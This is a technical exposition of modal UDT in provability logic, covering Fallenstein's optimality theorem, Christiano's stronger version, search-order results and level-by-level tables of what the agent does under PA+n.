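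The theorem guarantees that for each problem, some member of the modal UDT family wins. The formula φ can differ from problem to problem, so the theorem doesn't provide a single agent that wins on every problem.

To search in PA+φ, the agent uses φ in its tests just as it uses the consistency axiom in PA+n:

S(j,i) = □(φ → (UDTᵢ(u) → uⱼ)).

Since φ is closed, it contains none of the variables uⱼ. These variables still occur only inside □, so the agent still takes exactly one action on every problem.

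### The added axiom

Fallenstein's φ encodes the true action-outcome map f. It is the conjunction of the one true entry in each row of the table: constant agent 1 gets outcome f(1), constant agent 2 gets outcome f(2), and so on for all m actions.

If the problem contains no □, its entries consist only of ⊤, ⊥ and the ordinary connectives, so we can work out their truth values by hand, and PA already proves φ. Adding φ therefore changes nothing, and modal UDT gets the best available outcome with PA alone. Examples are the choice between 5 and 10 dollars and Newcomb's problem.

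The problem whose payout depends on the consistency of PA needs more. Action 1 leads to outcome 1 if PA is consistent, and action 2 does if it is not. Both true entries in the table are ¬□⊥, so PA+φ is PA+1. With PA alone, the agent takes action 2 and gets the worse outcome:

1. If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything. The agent's first test then succeeds, and it takes action 1.
2. PA can prove step 1, so it can also prove that the agent takes action 2 only if PA is consistent. In that case action 2 leads to outcome 2. PA therefore proves "if the agent takes action 2, it gets outcome 2", and the last of the four tests succeeds.
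3. The first test, for action 1 and outcome 1, fails. If it succeeded, PA would prove that the agent takes action 1 only if PA is consistent. Combined with step 1, this would be a proof in PA that PA is consistent.
4. The second and third tests fail too. If one of them were the first to succeed, the agent would take action 2 and get outcome 1, or take action 1 and get outcome 2. Neither can happen, because PA is in fact consistent.

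The loop therefore ends at the last test. An agent that took action 1 without proving anything would have done better.

The axiom φ gives modal UDT the true map, but it describes only the constant agents, and modal UDT still has to derive the consequences itself. The spurious proofs described in the background section show that this step can go wrong even when an agent has all the relevant facts about its world. The theorem rules that out for modal UDT. A sufficiently strong consistency axiom that doesn't mention the map can replace φ, as the next section explains.

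### The proof, step by step

Let t be the best outcome in the true map, and let r be the lowest-numbered action that leads to it. No agent can do better than t, because every agent takes some action i and then gets f(i). As before, A₁, …, Aₘ are the formulas for the agent's action and U₁, …, Uₖ those for the outcome it gets. We show that the loop stops at (t,r), so the agent takes action r and gets outcome t.

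**The test for (t,r) succeeds.**

1. By provable extensionality, GL proves Aᵣ → (Uₜ ↔ Pₜ(cᵣ)). In words, if the agent takes action r, it gets outcome t exactly if constant agent r does.
2. The entry Pₜ(cᵣ) is one of the statements that make up φ, so GL proves φ → Pₜ(cᵣ).
3. From steps 1 and 2, GL proves φ → (Aᵣ → Uₜ).
4. PA proves everything that GL proves, so S(t,r) is true.

**No earlier test succeeds.** Suppose one did, and let (j,i) be the first pair whose test succeeds.

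5. The loop stops at (j,i), so the agent takes action i, and Aᵢ is true.
6. PA+φ proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ. Since PA is sound and φ is true, this conditional is true. Its "if" part is true by step 5, so Uⱼ is true as well, and the agent gets outcome j.
7. By extensionality, every agent that takes action i gets f(i), so f(i) = j.
8. The loop goes from best to worst. If (j,i) comes before (t,r), then either j is better than t, or j is t and i is lower than r. The first is impossible because t is the best outcome in the map, and the second because r is the lowest-numbered action that leads to t.

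Spurious proofs are harmless because of step 6. When the agent acts on a conditional, it makes the "if" part true, so the outcome must follow.

The proof uses *extensionality* at steps 1 and 7. Step 7 requires only that agents who take the same action get the same outcome. In step 1, the agent's own axioms must prove this, because the agent has to infer a conclusion about itself from a fact about the constant agent r. The theorem therefore requires *provable* extensionality.

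Step 6 requires *soundness*; consistency would not be enough. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, adding the false axiom □⊥ to PA produces no contradiction. On the problem above, an agent with this axiom can prove that action 2 leads to outcome 1. It can't prove the same of action 1, because that would again give PA a proof of its own consistency. So it takes action 2 and gets outcome 2.

The proof uses best-first search at step 8. If the loop went from worst to best, steps 1 to 7 would still hold, but an earlier pair could have a worse outcome. Choosing between $5 and $10, such an agent would first look for a way to get $5, find one, and take the $5.

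The proof uses only the entry Pₜ(cᵣ) of φ, so applying the theorem to a given problem doesn't require axioms that settle the whole table. It is enough for the axioms to be true and to prove that some best action leads to the best outcome. Adding more true axioms does no harm.

### An application: retro blackmail

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), a longer companion to Soares and Fallenstein's paper on counterpossible reasoning, describes a problem on which causal decision theory does badly. A researcher has obtained the agent's original source code and can release a virus that would cost the agent and the researcher $150 million each. The agent can stop the virus by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only after becoming confident that the agent will pay.

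A causal agent treats the researcher's prediction as fixed, since the researcher read its code in the past. If the virus has been released, the agent loses less by paying than by refusing, so it pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. Even if the agent gets the chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides, it won't do so to prevent this, because it treats the prediction as unaffected by anything it does now.

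Suppose the researcher predicts the agent by running its code. Let action 1 be paying and action 2 refusing. The outcomes, from best to worst, are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. An agent that refuses never faces the virus, and an agent that pays does, so

P₁(a) = ¬a₁, P₂(a) = a₁, P₃(a) = a₁ ∧ ¬a₁.

These formulas contain no □, so the problem is provably extensional and PA alone is strong enough. The best outcome in the map is losing nothing, and modal UDT refuses to pay. If the researcher instead looked for a proof that the agent will pay, the formulas would contain □a₁, and the theorem would not apply.

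### Christiano's stronger version

The theorem gives no guarantee to an agent whose axioms are too weak to prove what the best action leads to. Paul Christiano suggested a version that does, and *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, a follow-up post, contains the proof. It compares modal UDT with a single rival:

**Theorem.** Let T be any modal decision theory and P any provably extensional problem. If φ is true, and PA+φ proves which action T takes on P and which outcome T gets, then modal UDT searching for proofs in PA+φ gets an outcome on P at least as good as T's.

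For the proof, let r now be the action the rival takes and t the outcome it gets. Write B₁, …, Bₘ for the formulas that describe the rival's action and V₁, …, Vₖ for those that describe its outcome. By assumption, GL proves φ → Bᵣ and φ → Vₜ.

1. Extensionality, applied to the rival, gives Bᵣ → (Vₜ ↔ Pₜ(cᵣ)). With the two assumptions, GL proves φ → Pₜ(cᵣ). The agent has learned from the rival what action r leads to.
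2. This is all that the first half of the earlier proof needed from φ. The same argument gives φ → (Aᵣ → Uₜ), so modal UDT's test for (t,r) succeeds.
3. The loop therefore stops at (t,r) or at an earlier pair. The outcome in that pair is t or something better, and the agent really gets it, by steps 5 and 6 of the earlier proof.

Fallenstein's theorem is the special case in which the rival is a constant agent that always takes a best action. PA proves which action this agent takes, and φ states which outcome it gets.

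The stronger version is useful when we don't know whether the axioms are strong enough for the best outcome. Suppose action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent and nothing otherwise, while action 2 always pays $5. The formulas are

P₁(a) = a₁ ∧ ¬□⊥, P₂(a) = ¬a₁, P₃(a) = a₁ ∧ □⊥.

The best available outcome is $10, and an agent that searches in PA+1 gets it. PA alone can't prove that constant agent 1 gets $10, but it proves that constant agent 2 gets $5. So modal UDT with PA alone gets at least $5.

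In this case the agent gets exactly $5. If PA were inconsistent, the first test would succeed and the agent would take the risky action. A proof that the risky action pays $10 would therefore again let PA prove its own consistency. No such proof exists, so the agent takes the safe action.

If we list the safe action first, the same agent gets $10. If PA were inconsistent, the agent would then take the safe action. So PA can prove that if the agent takes the risky action, PA is consistent and the action pays $10. The second test therefore succeeds, and the agent takes the risky action. The agent is guaranteed $5 however we number the actions, but whether it gets the extra $5 depends on the numbering.

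The theorem guarantees optimality only relative to rivals whose behavior can be derived from the agent's axioms. It does not address whether comparing the agent only with these rivals is fair.

### What happens with other search orders

Benson-Tilsen's 2014 paper shows more precisely why the search has to start from the best outcome. It considers an agent that has a separate list of possible payoffs for each action. The agent goes through each list and stores the first payoff for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this payoff". It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff, or the highest-numbered of these actions if there is a tie.

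The paper assumes that the universe is *transparent*, meaning that PA proves the true payoff of every action. No axioms are missing, so if the agent chooses badly, the cause must be its search order.

The first result is that, for each action, the agent stores either the true payoff or the first one it tries. The search can't go past the true payoff, because PA proves it. Suppose the search stops earlier, at a false payoff. Then PA proves two different payoffs for the same action, so it proves that the agent doesn't take that action. It follows that PA proves every payoff for the action, including the first one the agent tries, so the agent stores that one.

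The order of the rest of each list is therefore irrelevant. To state which action the agent takes, Benson-Tilsen defines a relation between actions. Action x *dominates* action y if both the true payoff of x and the payoff the agent tries first for x are higher than the payoff it tries first for y. (A tie counts in favor of the action with the higher number.) An agent never takes a dominated action that is better than the one that dominates it:

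1. Suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take y. Then the agent stores for y the payoff it tries first.
2. For x, it stores either the true payoff or the one it tries first. Both are higher than what it has stored for y, so it doesn't take y.
3. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if it is provable that the agent doesn't take y, then the agent doesn't take y".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent doesn't take y, and so the agent doesn't.

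The argument never uses the true payoff of y, which could be very large. The full theorem states that there is always exactly one action that both dominates every better action and is dominated by no worse action, and that the agent takes this action.

With two actions, the agent misses the better one exactly if the worse one dominates it. In the choice between 5 and 10 dollars, this gives the following results:

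| Payoff tried first for the 5 | Payoff tried first for the 10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | the 5 |
| 10 | 0 | the 5 |
| 0 | 0 | the action with the higher number |
| 0 | 5 | the 10 |
| 10 | 10 | the 10 |

The first row is the original 5-and-10 problem. For the 5, the true payoff and the first payoff the agent tries are both 5. Both exceed the 0 it tries first for the 10, so the 5 dominates the 10. In the second row, the agent starts from the highest payoff for the wrong action and still takes the 5.

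In the last row, the 5 can't dominate the 10, because its true payoff is less than the 10 that the agent tries first for the other action. We can also check this directly by supposing that PA proves the agent doesn't take the 10. The agent then stores a payoff of 10 for taking it. It stores more than 5 for the other action only if PA also proves that the agent doesn't take the 5, and a sound theory can't prove both. So the agent takes the 10, which makes what PA proved false.

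An agent that knows which action is better needs to start its search from a high payoff only for that action, but such an agent has no need to search. Benson-Tilsen concludes that the only search order that works whatever the actions pay is to try the highest possible payoff first for every action, or "infinity" if there is no highest payoff. Under any other order, the action whose first-tried payoff is lowest may be dominated by another action that pays more than that first-tried payoff, and the agent will then never take the dominated action, however much it pays. If there are only finitely many possible payoffs, this argument doesn't rule out starting from the second-highest payoff for the action that wins ties, but this exception is harmless.

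The same conclusion holds for any agent that learns about the world only by asking which payoffs are provable for which actions. Suppose there is an action that such an agent would never take after learning that PA proves it won't. PA can verify this from the agent's code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent doesn't take the action, whatever its payoff. The agent then does badly in a world where that action has a high enough payoff. To do well in all such simple worlds, an agent has to play chicken in some form.

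### Best-first search as implicit chicken

Modal UDT goes through outcomes rather than actions, but the effect is the same. It tries outcome 1 for every action before trying outcome 2 for any, so outcome 1 comes first for each action. This corresponds to the last row of the table and is why modal UDT needs no separate chicken step.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* argues that PA can never prove that the agent doesn't take some action, which is slightly too strong. If the agent chooses between 5 and 10 dollars and the 10 is listed first, PA proves that it takes the 10, and therefore that it doesn't take the 5. Soares and Fallenstein allow for such cases in the conference paper.

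According to a comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein verified that the optimality result should also hold for a version of modal UDT that plays chicken explicitly.

### Origin and publication

The theorem began as a result about agents that can only find proofs up to a fixed length. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher, worked it out with Nate Soares and Fallenstein during a two-day visit to MIRI. Such agents need no halting oracle, but the proof is more complicated because it has to keep track of how long each argument is. Fallenstein then transferred the idea to provability logic, where length doesn't matter, and posted the short proof given above. Fallenstein's posts describe the version with bounded proofs as unpublished.

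A year earlier, Barasz and colleagues had looked for a useful sense in which a program could be optimal against other programs that reason about it. They ran into several obstacles, which they compare with older impossibility results by Anderlini and Canning for Turing machines that can read each other's source code. Fallenstein's theorem doesn't contradict this, because it covers only extensional problems. That excludes playing against an opponent such as FairBot, which cooperates only with players that provably cooperate and so can treat two players differently even though they make the same move.

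The theorem doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal or conference proceedings. The closest published work is Soares and Fallenstein's paper, in a Springer volume of conference proceedings. It shows that the agent gets the best outcome for which PA has a proof. It includes neither the extra axioms nor the extensionality condition, so it doesn't establish when the best provable outcome is also the best available one. Benson-Tilsen's theorem was published as a MIRI technical report.

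There also seems to be no machine-checked proof, although researchers have formalized related work in the proof-checking language Lean. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formalized programs that search for proofs of limited length about each other's behavior, mainly in the Prisoner's Dilemma. As far as they know, theirs is the first machine-checked treatment of programs with such limits. FormalizedFormalLogic's *ProvabilityLogic* is a Lean library for logics such as GL, and its developers were still updating it in July 2026. The optimality proof is short and, given the fixed-point theorem and the soundness of PA, needs only extensionality and some propositional logic, so checking it by machine should not be a large project.

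## Finding how strong the axioms must be

The axiom φ in Fallenstein's theorem states which outcome each action leads to, so anyone who can write φ down already knows the best action and has little use for the agent. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* credits Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff with the idea that a strong enough consistency axiom can replace φ on every provably extensional problem. To see why this works and how strong the axiom must be, we need a way to evaluate formulas that contain boxes.

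### Evaluating formulas by levels

The method evaluates a closed formula at levels 0, 1, 2, and so on. At each level the formula either holds or fails, according to these rules:

- ⊥ fails at every level.
- "And", "or", "not" and "if" work as usual within a level.
- □φ holds at a level if φ holds at every lower level.

There are no levels below 0, so every formula that starts with □ holds at level 0. The rest follows by working upwards:

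| Level | □⊥ | □□⊥ | □□□⊥ | ¬□⊥ | □¬□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | holds | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| 1 | fails | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| 2 | fails | fails | holds | holds | fails |
| 3 | fails | fails | fails | holds | fails |

In general, □ⁿ⊥ holds at the levels below n and fails from level n on.

We can think of the levels as imaginary situations. At level 0, PA is inconsistent and therefore proves everything. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At level 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, and so on. None of these situations is real, because every PA+n is in fact consistent, but PA cannot disprove any of them. PA therefore proves a closed formula only if the formula holds at every level. The converse is also true. For example, the formula ¬□⊥, which expresses that PA is consistent, fails at level 0, so PA does not prove it.

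The same method covers the stronger theories. The formula □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ) expresses "PA+n proves φ". At levels below n, ¬□ⁿ⊥ is false, so the conditional inside the box is true whatever φ is. PA+n therefore proves a closed formula if and only if the formula holds at every level from n on.

Logicians usually present this with Kripke models, which consist of "worlds" with arrows between them. □φ holds at a world if φ holds at every world its arrows lead to. In the models that fit GL, the truth of a closed formula at a world depends only on the length of the longest chain of arrows starting there, and this length is the level. Barasz and colleagues call the correspondence between models of GL and such chains a folk theorem.

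### Solving circular definitions

Levels also make it easy to find fixed points. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* works through the Gödel sentence, p ↔ ¬□p. At level 0, □p holds, so p fails. At every higher level, □p fails because p failed at level 0, so p holds. The formula ¬□⊥ has the same value as p at every level, so it is the fixed point.

For p ↔ □p, p holds at level 0, therefore also at level 1, and so on at every level, so the fixed point is ⊤. A definition such as p ↔ ¬p can't be evaluated this way, because the value of p at level 0 would depend on itself. If p occurs only inside □, its value at each level depends only on lower levels, so it can always be calculated.

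The calculation can also stop after finitely many levels. A box that fails at one level fails at every higher level, so each box changes its value at most once. If no box changes from one level to the next, none will change later, because each new level repeats the previous level's values. A definition of p with n boxes therefore settles by level n. The Gödel sentence has one box, so it settles by level 1, and Arbital includes level 2 only as a check.

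### Why closed formulas settle

For closed formulas, the depth to which the boxes are nested gives a bound.

**Theorem.** If the boxes in a closed formula are nested at most d deep, the formula has the same truth value at every level from d on. It is true of the natural numbers if and only if it holds at those levels.

This follows from a theorem that Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, a chapter of a textbook on provability logic, describes as one of the oldest results of the subject. The theorem states that GL proves every closed formula equivalent to one in *normal form*, which combines only formulas of the form □ⁱ⊥ by means of "and", "or", "not" and "if". As Boolos points out, it is enough to show how to find a normal form for □C when C is already in normal form. Levels tell us what it has to be:

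1. GL proves □ⁱ⊥ → □ⁱ⁺¹⊥ for every i. So in the list ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥, …, once one formula is true, all later ones are. The values at each level follow the same pattern, and the levels cover every way of choosing where the change occurs in a finite part of the list. If a formula in normal form holds at every level, GL therefore proves it from these implications by propositional logic.
2. If C holds at every level, GL proves C and hence □C. So □C is equivalent to ⊤.
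3. Otherwise, let k be the lowest level at which C fails. C holds at all levels below k, so □ᵏ⊥ → C holds at every level, and GL proves it. GL therefore also proves □ᵏ⁺¹⊥ → □C.
4. Level k is the only level at which □ᵏ⁺¹⊥ holds and □ᵏ⊥ fails. Since C fails there, C → (□ᵏ⁺¹⊥ → □ᵏ⊥) holds at every level, and GL proves it. GL therefore also proves □C → □(□ᵏ⁺¹⊥ → □ᵏ⊥). By Löb's axiom, the right-hand side implies □ᵏ⁺¹⊥.
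5. So □C is equivalent to □ᵏ⁺¹⊥. Both hold at levels 0 to k and fail above.

We can put any closed formula into normal form by working outwards from the innermost boxes. This keeps its value the same at every level and doesn't increase its depth. If C has depth d − 1 and its value has settled by level d − 1, then the first level k at which C fails, if there is one, is at most d − 1. So □ᵏ⁺¹⊥ has at most d boxes.

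The normal form of a formula of depth d is therefore a combination of ⊥, □⊥, …, □ᵈ⊥. From level d on, these are all false, so the formula's value is constant. They are also all false in the natural numbers, because PA is sound, so the formula's final value is its actual truth value.

Step 5 also justifies the test for provability. If C fails at level k, then "PA proves C" is equivalent to □ᵏ⁺¹⊥, which is false.

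The depth to which a formula's boxes are nested is only an upper bound on the level at which the formula settles. For example, □(□□⊥ → □⊥) has boxes nested three deep, but it settles at level 2. The formula inside the outer box fails only at level 1, so the whole formula is equivalent to □□⊥, which is false and fails at every level from 2 on.

Kashima and Kato (2023), in *Semantical cut-elimination for the provability logic of true arithmetic*, prove a related result for formulas with variables. The logic GLS adds all formulas of the form □A → A to the theorems of GL, and stays consistent because it drops the rule for putting a box in front of any theorem. Its theorems are exactly the formulas that are true of the natural numbers whatever arithmetic sentences replace the variables. Kashima and Kato show that a formula is a theorem of GLS if and only if it eventually becomes and stays true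 along every infinite sequence of worlds in which each world has an arrow to the one before it. The levels 0, 1, 2, … are such a sequence. They note that an older textbook by Chagrov and Zakharyaschev contains essentially the same characterisation.

### A consistency axiom in place of φ

We can now replace the axiom φ by one that doesn't mention the problem.

**Theorem.** Suppose the boxes in the formulas of a provably extensional problem are nested at most d deep. Then for every n ≥ d, modal UDT searching for proofs in PA+n gets the best outcome any modal agent can get on that problem.

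The entries in the problem's table are closed formulas of depth at most d, and φ is the conjunction of the true ones. By the previous theorem, φ holds at every level from d on, so PA+n proves φ whenever n ≥ d. The axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true. By the proof of the basic theorem, an agent gets the best outcome if its axioms are true and prove that some best action leads to that outcome.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* slightly overstates the reason when it claims that a large enough consistency axiom decides "every modal formula". This is true only of closed formulas, since no consistency axiom decides the formula p, for example. The entries in the table are all closed, so this doesn't affect the argument. The post first described the decidability result as an unpublished folk theorem, with a proof in an alternate draft of the paper on FairBot, but a note at the end corrects this and credits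 Boolos.

We can apply the theorem by counting how deeply the boxes are nested, without knowing which action is best or working out the table. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions or outcomes, so modal UDT with PA+5 is optimal on every provably extensional problem whose boxes are nested at most five deep. No single n works for problems of every depth, as the next section shows.

For a particular problem, a weaker theory may be enough. To find one, we evaluate the entries of the table up to level d and read off the true map. We then take the entry that gives the best outcome for a best action, and find the level s from which it holds permanently. PA+s is strong enough because it proves that entry. If several actions lead to the best outcome, we can use the one with the lowest s. Suppose action 1 pays $10 if PA does not prove □□⊥ → □⊥ and nothing otherwise, while action 2 always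 pays $5. The entry for $10 is ¬□(□□⊥ → □⊥), which has depth 3 but holds from level 2 on, so the agent gets the $10 with PA+2.

The method doesn't extend to every question in arithmetic. Let PA+ω be the theory that contains the axioms of every PA+n. Barasz and colleagues mention its consistency as an example of a statement that no PA+n can decide. A problem whose payout depended on that statement couldn't be formulated in GL, because every closed formula of GL is decidable in some PA+n.

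### How to calculate what the agent does

The bound tells us when the agent is sure to succeed. To find out what it does with weaker axioms, we can run modal UDT itself level by level. Provable extensionality makes this simple, because the outcome at each level depends only on the action at that level and the table of the problem:

```
for each level L = 0, 1, 2, ...:
    test (j,i) passes if, at every level from n to L-1,
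        the agent did not take action i, or outcome j occurred
    action at L  = the action in the first test that passes,
                   or action 1 if none does
    outcome at L = the outcome whose entry in the row for that
                   action holds at level L
```

As before, the tests come in the order (1,1), (1,2), and so on, with the outcome first and the action second. If there are no levels from n to L − 1, every test passes.

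A test that fails at one level fails at all higher levels, because the checks at those levels include the earlier failure. It is safe to stop when all the tests have the same results at two successive levels, provided both levels are at least n and at least d. The entries of the table no longer change once the level reaches both n and d, so tests with the same results produce the same action and outcome, which in turn leave the test results unchanged. With m actions and k outcomes there are mk tests, so the results can change at most mk times after that level. Waiting only for the action to repeat is not safe, as the second example below shows.

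### A payout that depends on the consistency of PA

In the problem from the previous section, action 1 leads to outcome 1 if PA is consistent, and action 2 leads to outcome 1 if PA is inconsistent. In each case, the other action leads to outcome 2. The problem's boxes are nested one deep. Action 2 is the right action at level 0, where PA counts as inconsistent, and action 1 is the right action from level 1 on.

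The calculation for modal UDT with PA (n = 0) is as follows. The column "1 → 2", for example, contains the result of testing for a proof that action 1 leads to outcome 2.

| Level | Right action | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 2 | Agent takes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | fail | pass | pass | pass | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | fail | fail | pass | pass | 1 | 1 |
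| 3 | 1 | fail | fail | fail | pass | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | fail | fail | fail | pass | 2 | 2 |

At level 0 every test passes, so the agent takes action 1, which is wrong there. This makes the first test fail at level 1. The second test still passes because the agent hasn't taken action 2 at any lower level, so the agent takes action 2, which is also wrong there. At level 2, the agent takes action 1 because it has found that action 1 leads to outcome 2. But action 1 leads to outcome 1 at this level, so that test fails too. Only the last test remains, and it passes from level 3 on because the agent then takes action 2 and gets outcome 2.

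The actions at successive levels are 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, …, and the sequence settles at 2, which is the action the agent actually takes. It therefore gets the worse outcome, the same result as in the previous section's argument without levels.

In the table, "If the agent takes action 2, it gets outcome 2" holds at every level, so PA proves it, and modal UDT with PA takes action 2 whatever its default is. This contradicts Fallenstein's passing remark that modal UDT with PA can't prove anything about what either action leads to in this problem, and so takes its default action.

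With PA+1, level 0 no longer counts:

| Level | Right action | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 2 | Agent takes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | pass | pass | fail | pass | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | pass | pass | fail | pass | 1 | 1 |

The agent still makes the wrong choice at level 0, but this has no effect on its tests. From level 1 on, it takes action 1 and gets outcome 1, the best outcome, as the theorem guarantees for n ≥ 1. The two tests for action 2 also pass, because PA+1 proves that the agent doesn't take action 2, but the agent never acts on these spurious proofs.

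*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* discusses an "escalating" version of the agent, which adds 1 to n each time a test fails, so its later searches can find proofs that the earlier ones failed. An escalating agent that starts from PA does no better here. Its actions are again 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, …, because it runs the test for the right action and the best outcome first, while it is still using PA, and that test fails.

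### When stronger axioms do worse

In the next example, the payout depends on whether PA+1 is consistent. If it is, action 1 gets outcome 1 and action 2 gets outcome 2. If it isn't, the outcomes are swapped. "PA+1 is consistent" is the formula ¬□□⊥, which holds from level 2 on, so action 1 is right at those levels and action 2 is right at levels 0 and 1. Because the boxes are nested two deep, PA+2 is certain to be strong enough.

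With PA, the agent does the following:

| Level | Right action | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 2 | Agent takes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | fail | pass | pass | pass | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | fail | pass | pass | fail | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | fail | fail | pass | fail | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | fail | fail | fail | fail | 1 (default) | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | fail | fail | fail | fail | 1 (default) | 1 |

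The actions are 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, …, and the agent gets the best outcome. But PA proves nothing about what either action leads to, and the agent succeeds only because its default happens to be the right action. With action 2 as the default, it would take action 2 from level 4 on and get the worse outcome. Fallenstein's remark described this situation.

With PA+1, level 0 drops out of the tests:

| Level | Right action | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 2 | Agent takes | Outcome |
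|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | fail | pass | pass | pass | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | fail | fail | pass | pass | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | fail | fail | fail | pass | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | fail | fail | fail | pass | 2 | 2 |

The actions are now 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, …, and the agent gets the worse outcome. The stronger axioms allow it to prove that action 2 leads to outcome 2. PA can't prove this, because at level 1 the agent with PA takes action 2 and gets outcome 1. The agent with PA+1 acts on its proof, so it never reaches the default action, which would have led to the better outcome.

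PA+2 excludes levels 0 and 1. The agent takes action 1 at level 2, where that action is right, and the first test passes from then on. So the agent gets the best outcome with PA and with PA+2 or any stronger theory, but not with PA+1.

The pattern is general. Suppose action 1 is right from level t on and action 2 is right before that.

- If n ≥ t, the first level that counts is one where action 1 is right, so the agent takes action 1 and keeps taking it.
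- If n = t − 1, the agent takes action 1 at level n and gets outcome 2, then takes action 2 at level t and gets outcome 2 again. After one more attempt at action 1, it settles on action 2.
- If n is lower than t − 1, there is at least one level after n at which the agent takes action 2 and gets outcome 1. This blocks the proof that action 2 leads to outcome 2, and the agent falls back on its default.

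If the default is action 1, only the agent whose axioms are one step too weak loses. If the default is action 2, every agent with n below t loses.

These results are consistent with Christiano's version of the optimality theorem, which guarantees that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival whose action and outcome its axioms can prove. Adding true axioms can only enlarge this set of rivals, so the guaranteed outcome never gets worse. But neither PA nor PA+1 proves that any rival gets outcome 1 here. The agent does better than its guarantee with PA and loses that extra benefit with PA+1. Below the bound, success with one theory doesn't imply success with a stronger one, so we have to calculate what the agent does.

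The order of the two actions also matters. If we reverse it, the agent gets the best outcome on every problem in this family with every PA+n, including PA. It first tries the action that is right at the low levels, and keeps taking it until it leads to the worse outcome at some level that counts. At the next level it tries the other action, which is right from then on.

Barasz and colleagues found a similar dependence on depth in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their program WaitFairBot_K cooperates exactly if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. They state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will not achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K if K is large enough, but they omit the proof because of its length. Levels make a short proof possible. At levels 0 to K, PA+K counts as inconsistent, so WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone, just as DefectBot does.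 The opponent's action at level K depends only on lower levels, so it is the same against both programs. If K is large enough, the opponent has settled on defecting against DefectBot by level K, so it also defects against WaitFairBot_K there. From level K + 1 on, WaitFairBot_K would need a proof that the opponent cooperates at every level from K up. No such proof exists because the opponent defects at level K, so WaitFairBot_K continues to defect.

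### A program that does the calculation

Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote a Haskell program that works out what modal UDT does on a given problem. It extends Barasz and Herreshoff's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *A primer on provability logic*, Fallenstein had been unsure whether the techniques behind that program would carry over to UDT.

The agent's code is a few lines long and closely follows the loop that defines modal UDT. It takes the number n, a description of the universe and a default action. Fallenstein liked this format because it makes small variations on the agent easy to write and test.

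Neither program searches through proofs. When Patrick LaVictoire announced the paper by Barasz and colleagues, he explained that they read off the result of a match in the situation where PA, PA+1 and all the later theories are consistent. This result is the value that eventually persists as the levels increase. The earlier program also helped the group find PrudentBot, one of the paper's main results. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against programs that always cooperate. According to LaVictoire, the group found nothing that good until they had the program.

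According to the primer, deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input's length. Closed formulas are much easier, because they need only a table with one column for each part of the formula and one row for each level up to its depth. This table has at most about as many cells as the square of the formula's length. For the agent, the number of rows is at most the larger of n and d, plus the number of tests, plus one or two rows to confirm that nothing changes. A problem with ten actions and ten outcomes needs little more than a hundred rows if n and d are small.

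Fallenstein and Soares wrote their program quickly, gave no guarantee that it was correct, and asked others to check the code. But early on, the program's result for a version of Newcomb's problem contradicted a proof they had worked out on a whiteboard, and they found an error in the proof.

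## Problems built to punish a given agent

The depth bound gives an n for each provably extensional problem, but no n is large enough for all of them. The reason goes back to an informal argument by the LessWrong user drnickbone. For any decision theory, whether or not its agents search for proofs, one can describe an apparently fair problem on which it does worse than some simple rival.

### Simulating someone other than the player

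drnickbone aimed the argument at timeless decision theory (TDT), a relative of UDT that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed. A TDT agent takes only one box in Newcomb's problem, because it treats its own choice and the predictor's simulation of it as linked. In drnickbone's first problem, the predictor doesn't simulate the player. It simulates a TDT agent facing this same problem, and puts $1,000,000 in the second box if that agent takes the second box alone. The first box contains $1,000 as usual. The predictor announces all of this except what the simulated agent did.

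A TDT player knows that its choice will match the simulated one, so it takes only the second box and gets $1,000,000. Any other player can work out that the simulated agent takes only the second box, and that this box is therefore full whatever the player does, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If the first box contained almost $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, the other players would get nearly twice as much as the TDT player.

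The second problem has ten boxes, and the player may take one. The predictor has repeatedly simulated a TDT agent on the problem and put $1,000,000 in the box that this agent was least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there was a tie. A TDT player therefore has at most a one in ten chance of taking the box with the money, which it achieves by choosing each box with equal probability. The resulting tie puts the money in box 1, and players that don't use TDT can work this out and take that box.

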